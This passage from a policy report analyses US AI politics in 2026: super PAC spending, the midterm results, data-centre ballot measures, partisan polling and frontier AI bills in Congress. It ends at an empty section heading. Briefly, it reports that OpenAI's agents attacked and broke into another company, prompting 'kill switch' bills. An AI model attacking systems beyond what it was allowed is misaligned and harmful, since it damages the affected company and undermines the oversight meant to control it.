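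Public First started a few months later as a counterweight. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it, and it has a super PAC for each party. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm and that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for staff and general advertising frees other donors' money for campaigns.

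Two newer groups, which Gage calls populist, mainly attack candidates. Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic". Its donors include OpenAI employees and unions of teachers and professors, and it had raised $11.7 million by October (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Gage says the populists worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself, so their victories may not advance rules on catastrophic risk.

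### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the elections range from about $72 million to more than $180 million, mainly because some count spending and others count donations. Gage's figures cover independent expenditures, meaning money a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a separate count by the technology writer Molly White. The largest figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which adds up what AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups on both sides.

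| Total | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November: $27.9 million from the industry side, $44.4 million from safety and populist groups | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $48 million | Safety side only, up to mid-October, including individual donors | Curi |
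| Over $180 million | Donations to super PACs and nonprofits on both sides, whether or not the groups had spent them | Campaign Legal Center |

The first two totals are close, and they probably differ because the trackers count different committees as AI-focused. A figure of $250 million also circulated after the election, but *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes cryptocurrency money in that total. Cryptocurrency groups accounted for about $170 million, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI, in agreement with the figure Stan reports.

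Leading the Future started with about $100 million, according to Stan, and finished with just over $20 million. Yet the whole industry side reported only $27.9 million of independent expenditures. The other $50 million or so may have gone to state races, general advertising and running costs, and some of it may have been pledges that never arrived. Curi reports that Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

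The table's spending totals leave out state elections, where the industry was much stronger. Jenkins cites an estimate that over $20 million of AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone into state races by August. Adding that to the industry's $27.9 million in federal spending gives about $48 million, slightly more than its opponents spent on federal races. The safety groups therefore outspent the industry in races for Congress, but may not have done so when state races are included.

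### The New York primary

The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary on 23 June for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the view of Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group had opposed SB 1047, that Leading the Future wanted to warn other politicians that they would become targets if they pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. Public First wanted to show that such politicians could count on help.

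Public First and its allies spent about $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what the industry spent against him. Other totals for the race are lower because they cover fewer groups. Sledge's total of $21.3 million, for example, includes only the two main networks.

Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. The industry had helped to defeat Bores, but Lasher also supported AI rules. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a pause on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

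The primary is poor evidence that industry attacks work, because Lasher was already expected to win and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had given $10 million to support him. The primary is also poor evidence that money can elect a champion of AI safety, since $19 million in spending failed to elect one.

It is harder to tell whether the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, now the general counsel of Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks certainly made him nationally known. But candidates in crowded primaries often start in single digits, and Bores also had $19 million of advertising supporting him. A researcher could separate these causes only with polls taken after the attacks began and before most of that supportive spending arrived.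 Calvin also has an interest in claiming that the backlash helped Bores, because that would discourage the industry from attacking the next sponsor of a safety bill.

The attacks did bring in money for the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began donating after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he feared that politicians would be too frightened to talk about AI. The effect on voters was smaller. Rogelberg cites a survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

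### Results in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They gained at least seven Senate seats, according to an early Associated Press count reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They also gained more than 40 House seats, according to Gage.

A super PAC's overall win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because a group can back dozens of candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, which advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. The table therefore omits safe seats and lists the other general-election candidates whose results Gage reports.

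| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida). Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) |

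Graham's Senate race was the industry's largest bet. Leading the Future spent $3.2 million on her according to federal records, or $4.8 million according to press reports. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Hashim treats this as the only competitive race the network entered, while Gage counts three. They may disagree partly about Buckhout, since White lists Leading the Future's $509,000 for her as primary spending.

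Party matched the results better than network support did. Twelve of the 13 candidates in the table were Democrats who won or Republicans who lost, while only eight were Public First candidates who won or Leading the Future candidates who lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, the industry network, beat the Republican backed by Public First, the safety network. Thirteen candidates are too few for firm conclusions, and Wiener's San Francisco seat was never likely to go to a Republican. Still, if AI had decided these races, Public First's Republicans should have done better.

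Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates in the general election and Tomorrow Together opposed six, and all of them lost. Gage counts this as "11 for 11", but both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so they opposed ten people in total. Nine were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. The Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but many other things could have decided a single race.

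### Data centres on the ballot

Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. The measures varied a good deal. According to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for companies that want tax breaks.

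These votes are better evidence of opinion than the congressional races because people voted directly on the question, without a candidate's party or personality affecting their choice. But towns that vote on data centres are usually places where someone has proposed one or organised against them, so 40 out of 41 overstates opposition in a typical town. High Democratic turnout may also have increased the vote against data centres, although opposition is strong in both parties.

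### Separating AI from the Democratic wave

Advocates and some Democrats saw the elections as a mandate to regulate AI. Kleinman (2026) said on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, in *The pro-human movement is winning*, that Americans had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. Trahan (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, made a similar argument in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. Neither explanation fits the defeat of Public First's Republicans very well.

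Many voters had also heard little about AI from the super PACs. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that the two main networks' advertisements largely avoided the subject. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives examples from more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A voter who responded to either advertisement was not expressing a view on AI. In Florida's race for governor, both networks even supported the same Republican, Byron Donalds.

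A better test would compare candidates who had an AI group's support with similar candidates who did not. If Republican incumbents without any AI money did 9 points worse than in 2024, and those with industry backing in districts with the same voting history did 10 points worse, the wave would account for 9 points and the backing for at most 1. Even that point might have another cause, because groups choose which races to enter. Guardrails Alliance looked for vulnerable opponents, and Leading the Future preferred safe seats. A group could avoid this problem by showing an advertisement about a candidate's AI donors in randomly chosen towns and comparing the votes there with those elsewhere.

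Gage and Stan tallied wins and losses, which isn't enough to answer the question. Gage warns that the effects of the populists' spending and the wave are "hard to separate". Committees did not have to file their post-election spending reports until 3 December, so a careful comparison would have been hard to finish within a month of the election.

Comparing candidates would also miss any effect that AI had on the Democratic wave. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. If that anxiety helped every Democrat equally, Democrats with and without an AI group's support would do equally well. A researcher could instead compare places where a company had proposed a data centre with similar places where none had. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026)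 argue more cautiously that AI touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. That seems the most likely account, and it implies that AI had a secondary effect of unknown size.

### Money on both sides

The advocates had plenty of public support and plenty of money, so the elections can't show that public opinion replaces money. A fair test would need a race in which the side with the more popular position spent much less and still won. The New York primary was nearly the reverse, because the safety groups outspent the industry and their candidate lost. The data centre measures could be the best test, but only if local records show what developers and their opponents spent.

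Much of the safety side's money also came from Anthropic and people who work in AI. This is an unusual source of funding for a campaign to regulate an industry, and it could disappear if the company's interests changed. Eliosoff's donations suggest that public concern can attract money from elsewhere, but he was worried about the industry's spending, so he might give less if that spending became less of a threat.

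Public opinion may have had more effect by making it harder for the industry to use its money. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races. The campaign-finance researchers and industry observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Stan reported that Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

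There are other explanations for the restraint. Leading the Future says it is saving money for 2028. Spending on Republicans in close races would also have looked like a bad investment once polls showed a Democratic wave, whatever voters thought of AI. The network had endorsed more than 15 Democrats by October, so many politicians evidently did not think its help would hurt them. Before the vote, Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that the test was whether candidates who took industry money lost and whether people clearly understood the money as a central reason. Several of these candidates did lose close races, but it remains unproven that people saw the money as a central reason.

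Industry money has probably become a liability for some Democrats in primaries, where rivals can use it against them with voters who distrust technology companies. The evidence is weaker for general elections. Fear of a super PAC can influence legislators even when its advertisements don't influence voters, but that fear probably shrank after November, because legislators considering sponsoring a testing bill can now point to industry-backed candidates who lost.

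### From data centres to catastrophic risk

Opposition to data centres grew largely without help from safety groups. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, said in OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) that he had not planned to campaign on the subject. Voters kept raising it after companies proposed four data centres in his district, and he won his primary. In Utah, however, Karianne Lisonbee attacked Representative Blake Moore over a huge proposed data centre in June's Republican primary and lost, according to Axios.

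Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls the local fights over data centers a proxy for anxiety about AI's effects on jobs and daily life. If so, politicians could use that anxiety to win support for rules on AI itself, but they could also respond by helping laid-off workers without regulating frontier models.

The local votes could affect frontier AI even if no voter was thinking about catastrophic AI risk. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion of US data-centre capacity. Less new capacity could slow the training of larger models. It would not make any model safer, though, and companies could give training priority on the computers they already have.

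Abdul El-Sayed's campaign for the Senate in Michigan came closest to joining the two causes. He called AI the most important issue of the election and linked it to jobs and the cost of living. He also wanted to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. Guardrails Alliance backed him, and he won a seat both parties had fought hard for. His victory shows that a candidate can ask for drastic limits on frontier AI and still win a competitive state, at least in a very good year for his party.

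## Republican and Democratic support for AI rules

By 2026 most Democrats in Congress wanted stricter rules for AI and most Republicans wanted few, but majorities of both parties' voters still favoured regulation. Political scientists call it partisan sorting when supporters of a position gather in one party until the position becomes identified with that party. Sorting threatens advocates because Republican allies helped them defend state laws, and a new federal law will need Republican votes in the Senate and probably President Trump's signature.

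### Voters

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, in which 77 per cent of Democrats, 72 per cent of independents and 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Later polls also found majorities in both parties, but the gap between the parties varied greatly with the question. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* breaks down the AI Policy Institute's June survey by party. *Trump and AI* is a poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, and Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers early October.

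| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 | Tech.co |
| Build no smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 84% | 83% | 1 | Tech.co |
| Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| Regulate AI more | 74% | 61% | 13 | Navigator Research |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
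| The government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Disapprove of Trump's AI policy | 86% | 18% | 68 | *Trump and AI* |

Republicans and Democrats agree most on specific safeguards and least on questions about Trump. This may be because Republicans who want safety tests are reluctant to say that a government run by a Republican has done too little. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* supports this explanation. In 2024, with Joe Biden in office, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Donald Trump in office, this had fallen to 61 per cent of Republicans and risen to 74 per cent of Democrats.

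Democrats have also become more worried about AI in general, while Republicans have become less worried. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 51 per cent in June 2025. The Republican share fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 50 per cent. Republicans had been the more worried party until then. The 22-point gap over the speed of development suggests that Democrats have since become more worried than Republicans, though that gap comes from a different survey question.

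Neither party has won voters' trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans over Democrats to handle AI by 42 to 40 per cent. That lead was within the margin of error, but Republicans trailed on every other issue in the poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage. An AP-NORC poll had Democrats ahead by 23 to 21 per cent, with 39 per cent trusting neither party. The New York Times/Siena poll probably pushed undecided people to pick a party, since 82 per cent chose one.

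These polls do not show voters dividing by party over AI rules. But few of them track Republicans' and Democrats' answers to the same question over several years, so a gradual split would be hard to detect.

### Members of Congress

Elected officials have divided much further along party lines. In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to an AI task force, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. By the summer of 2026, the journalist Anusha Mathur had used public statements and bills to classify 256 members of Congress for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 per cent in either party held the other party's usual view.

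Mathur's categories are rough, since a member can be enthusiastic about AI and still want companies to test it for dangerous abilities. She also let members dispute their labels, and she moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices complained. Only one Republican asked for a change, to be listed as very positive. Democrats evidently worried more about seeming hostile to AI than Republicans did about seeming friendly to it.

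The Republican minority that wants rules includes populists who distrust large technology companies. The best known is Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who has worked with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on both chatbots and catastrophic risk. Other Republicans shifted toward rules under electoral pressure. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, as saying in September that "we must slow down development of AI". Senator Susan Collins of Maine, also in a close race, called more mildly for balancing the technology's promise and its risks.

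David Sacks, the investor who has advised Trump on AI, leads the other camp. He says the warnings come from a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). Some Republicans are not clearly in either camp. Ted Cruz wrote the Senate's moratorium on state AI laws but took the extinction warnings of September 2026 seriously. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee that handles most AI bills, said in October 2026 that he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

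Democrats agree that AI needs rules but disagree on which ones, a dispute one party insider described as "various tribes warring in the dark". Irwin and colleagues describe a progressive wing, led by Bernie Sanders, that favours moratoriums and worker protections. Business-friendly members prefer milder versions, such as agreements that make data centres benefit the towns around them. Some Democrats want to start with measures that few people oppose, such as making state disclosure rules national. Another group has adopted the safety organisations' demands for independent audits and limits on chip exports.

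### Donors and campaign groups

The largest campaign networks, Leading the Future and Public First, have supported candidates in both parties to try to avoid partisan sorting. But most of the Republicans Public First supported lost in November, so a larger share of its remaining allies in Congress will be Democrats, even if its donors' intentions haven't changed.

Smaller groups are more partisan. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance mostly opposed Republicans. On the other side, Irwin and colleagues report that the directors of Innovation Council Action include executives from Sacks's investment firm and a consultant apparently involved in Vice President JD Vance's donor relations. If these groups grow while the two-party networks shrink, donations will also start to divide along party lines. Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September 2026, according to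 *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

The president can speed up sorting more than any donor can. Trump's remarks changed several times in ten weeks.

| Date | What Trump said or did |
|---|---|
| 13 September | Warned against slowing AI down but did not rule out some guardrails |
| 14 September | Called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail it needed was a strong, smart president |
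| Late September | Told company leaders at a summit to "self-regulate", and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" |
| October | Launched a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence |
| Early November | Told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was open to working with Democrats |
| 19 November | Told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" |

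Duster (2026) reported the first of these remarks in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, and ABC News covered the next day's outburst in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that the CBS interview left the level of safeguards unclear. Bloomberg reported the 19 November speech.

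Trump's tone changed more than his position. He objected throughout to anything that might let China overtake American companies, and he did not endorse a binding rule in any of these statements. But his administration began to treat the danger as real. At its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force ordered a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and assigned an official to set up incident reporting. Republicans can cite that work to support a modest safety bill or quote the posts about a hoax to oppose one.

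### How party leaders influence voters

Most people have little time to study AI policy, so many rely on cues about where their party stands. In a 2017 experiment, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told randomly chosen Americans that Trump supported either a conservative or a liberal version of a policy. Republicans became more supportive of whichever version they heard he favoured, especially if they knew little about politics.

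Trump's posts about AI seem to have had a weaker effect. In *Trump and AI*, a survey of voters on the two days after he called the risk a hoax, 73 per cent of Republicans still put safety first. Only 40 per cent of them approved of his AI policy, while 77 per cent approved of his performance as president. Another 42 per cent were unsure about the policy, so he may still be able to persuade them.

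Republicans did come to view AI itself more favourably. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that their net favourability towards AI, the share with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one, rose from −1 in September to +15 in early October. They may have been responding to Trump, or September may have been an unusually bad month for AI, since net favourability also rose by 10 points among all Americans and had been +17 among Republicans the previous December. Most Republicans in the same survey still wanted more regulation.

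An issue can also become partisan by association with other causes. Trump grouped AI warnings with climate change and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia. Basu calls this putting the debate into "partisan grammar". Republicans who already reject those causes can then reject AI safety without considering its arguments. Democrats make such associations too. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told Mathur that technology leaders who attended Trump's inauguration "make very easy enemies" for Democrats.

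Donors influence officials more directly than voters. In explaining Democrats' hesitation, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that AI money affected members of Congress. The industry's money may therefore slow partisan sorting by keeping some Democrats from opposing the industry.

### The climate precedent

Views of climate change show how far opinion can sort by party. In the late 1990s just under half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans, and by the early 2020s the gap was more than 50 points. Many politicians changed their positions too. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, proposed a limit on carbon emissions. In 2009 the House passed such a limit with only eight Republican votes, and the Senate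 never voted on it.

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared climate opinion with decades of news coverage. They concluded that Republican voters had reacted against Democratic politicians who championed climate action, and found less evidence that organised climate denial had driven the change in Republican opinion. If AI follows the same pattern, prominent Democrats could reduce Republican support for AI safety by championing it, even if Trump never attacks it. After November, those Democrats will be its most visible supporters in Congress.

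AI differs from climate policy in ways that mostly help advocates of AI rules. Fossil fuel production is concentrated in Republican states, where climate rules threatened jobs. The largest AI developers are mostly in California, and several of their leaders have asked for regulation. Republican voters also have their own reasons to distrust AI, including local data centres. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes activists with ties to the Tea Party, a conservative movement against big government, urging Republicans to take the data-centre protests seriously.

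Members of Congress have split along party lines faster on AI than they did on climate, though, and voters may follow. Climate advocates also had strong scientific agreement on their side, and the parties still split.

### Arguments that appeal to both parties

Advocates have tried to keep opinion from dividing along party lines by giving each party its own reasons to support rules. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but that they differed sharply over environmental harm and competition with other countries. Environmental arguments, such as those about AI's water use, are therefore a poor choice for a campaign that needs Republican support.

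National security arguments aimed at conservatives can work against regulation. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Swartz found that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead to China. In the Fox News poll, though, six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to make AI rules independently, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries. An advocate speaking to Republicans would probably do better proposing a rule against AI-made bioweapons than a treaty.

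Child protection has been the most effective argument with Republican officials. Marsha Blackburn cited the protection of children when she withdrew her support for the moratorium, and Republican state legislators defended Utah's combined bill on child and frontier safety. Appeals to faith and family have brought in religious leaders and broadcasters such as Glenn Beck, but there is less evidence that these appeals have changed a legislator's vote.

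Distrust of large companies is less bipartisan than it used to be. Pew found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly fell from 60 to 53 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while the Democratic share rose from 59 to 65 per cent. Republicans' views also depend on the company. In Navigator Research's October survey, their net favourability was +31 for Elon Musk and −12 for Mark Zuckerberg.

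Experiments on environmental messages suggest that advocates should not expect too much from changing their wording. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in 2013 that conservatives supported environmental protection much more after reading a message about purity and contamination instead of harm. But Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found in 2016 that several new justifications for climate policy did little to increase support. A useful experiment on AI would give Republicans different arguments for the same testing rule, then show some of them Trump's objections, because an argument that stops working once he objects would be of little use in a campaign.

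### What to do with a Democratic majority

After the midterms, Hashim argued that Democrats could pass a much stronger bill than the last Congress had considered, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He projected that they might hold 56 Senate seats and so need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. He also thought defeat would make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, and that Trump might sign a bill that had been unthinkable a year earlier. On this view, waiting for broader agreement would waste public anger and a rare majority.

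The first reason to move more cautiously is that Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even with 56 senators and Hashim's highest projection of 261 House members, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him. A bill that Trump sees as a Democratic victory might fail and, if Merkley and Stecula are right, turn Republican voters against the cause. Starting with disclosure rules, as some Democrats want, would give him a bill that is easier to sign, but those rules might add little to what the largest developers already do under state law.

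A law that one party passes alone can also be easier to undo. No Republican voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, President Biden's main climate law of 2022, and in 2025 Republicans ended many of its clean-energy tax credits early. The Affordable Care Act, which Democrats passed without Republican votes in 2010, survived an attempt at repeal in 2017, partly because millions of people had gained health insurance from it. A requirement to test AI systems would have less of this protection, because hardly anyone would notice losing it.

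But a testing requirement would be harder to repeal than a tax credit. Republicans could end the credits through a budget bill, which needs only a simple Senate majority. The Byrd Rule would probably keep the repeal of a testing requirement out of such a bill, so opponents would need 60 votes. It would be easier for them to cut the testing agency's funding or appoint officials who approved every model.

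## Frontier AI bills in Congress in 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute on frontier AI, but its members had written many bills, which grew stricter during the year. In June, the leading proposal would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. By December, all three main proposals would have left stronger state laws in force and let the government block a dangerous model. The Trump administration acted on its own and much faster, but in ways that a president can easily undo.

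### A draft that became a narrower bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state AI laws. According to LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts to join. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On 4 June they published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

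The draft would have made the strongest state rules national. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that there would be two audits a year. In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

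Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an advertising campaign by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) aimed at Trahan. Texas Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House, by contrast, was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

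On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced a rewritten version of the frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes duties that vary with a developer's size, including risk plans, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would have overridden state law only on the catastrophic risks it covered, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

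According to a later release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, that change won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called the new bill "meaningfully better" in a statement on Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less favourable.

Trahan's office says the sponsors rewrote the bill in response to criticism, which is fairly direct evidence that advocates changed a federal text. But the rewrite helped consumer groups more than safety groups. The consumer groups' laws were safe, while the California, New York and Illinois laws that safety groups had fought for remained vulnerable because their subject is catastrophic risk. ARI also paid for advertisements, so Trahan was not responding only to arguments and allies.

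### Where the bills stopped

Other members responded to the July security incidents. On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, links that bill to the attack by OpenAI's agents. In August, George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed monitoring how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. The announcement from Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, also cites the attack.

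The incidents can't explain the FRONTIER Act in the same way, because Obernolte and Trahan had already been negotiating for months. Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, did mention that week's news in her statement.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Position in mid-September 2026 | Who controlled the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Waiting in two House committees | The committees' Republican chairs |
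| House kill switch bill | Lieu (D), with Republican support | No floor vote | Republican committee chairs and House leaders |
| Senate safety bill | Josh Hawley (R), with Democratic support | Introduced, no vote scheduled | Republican committee chairs and Senate leaders |
| Senate kill switch bill | John Kennedy (R) | Due for introduction on 16 September | Kennedy, then committee chairs |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (independent) | No vote scheduled | Republican committee chairs and Senate leaders |
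| Negotiated Senate bill | John Thune (R), Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | No published text | The three negotiators |
| 11 other AI bills | Various | Through committee, but not to the House floor | House Republican leaders |

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but House leaders, who decide which bills the chamber debates, had not scheduled any of them. The FRONTIER Act was probably not among the 11, since LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on 23 July.

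On 16 September, the day before Saxena's article appeared, the House did pass a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. Voters had been complaining about their electricity bills for months, but few had complained about the lack of frontier AI audits.

*Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of both parties told the Associated Press they expected nothing to pass soon. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished business such as the budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." By Warner's standard, neither an AI system that broke into another company nor repeated warnings of extinction had been alarming enough.

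### The Senate negotiations

The most promising talks in September involved two senators who could have brought a bill to a vote, Majority Leader Thune and Commerce Committee Chair Cruz. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' account of the bill they were discussing with Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

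The negotiators had not decided how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill the following week. The three negotiators' plan was not among the main proposals in December.

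According to Stan, Cruz had earlier cancelled a committee meeting to amend and vote on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Parents and AI safety groups often campaign together, but committee time is limited, and by Cruz's account child safety took time that might have gone to frontier AI rules.

### The coalition letter of 16 September

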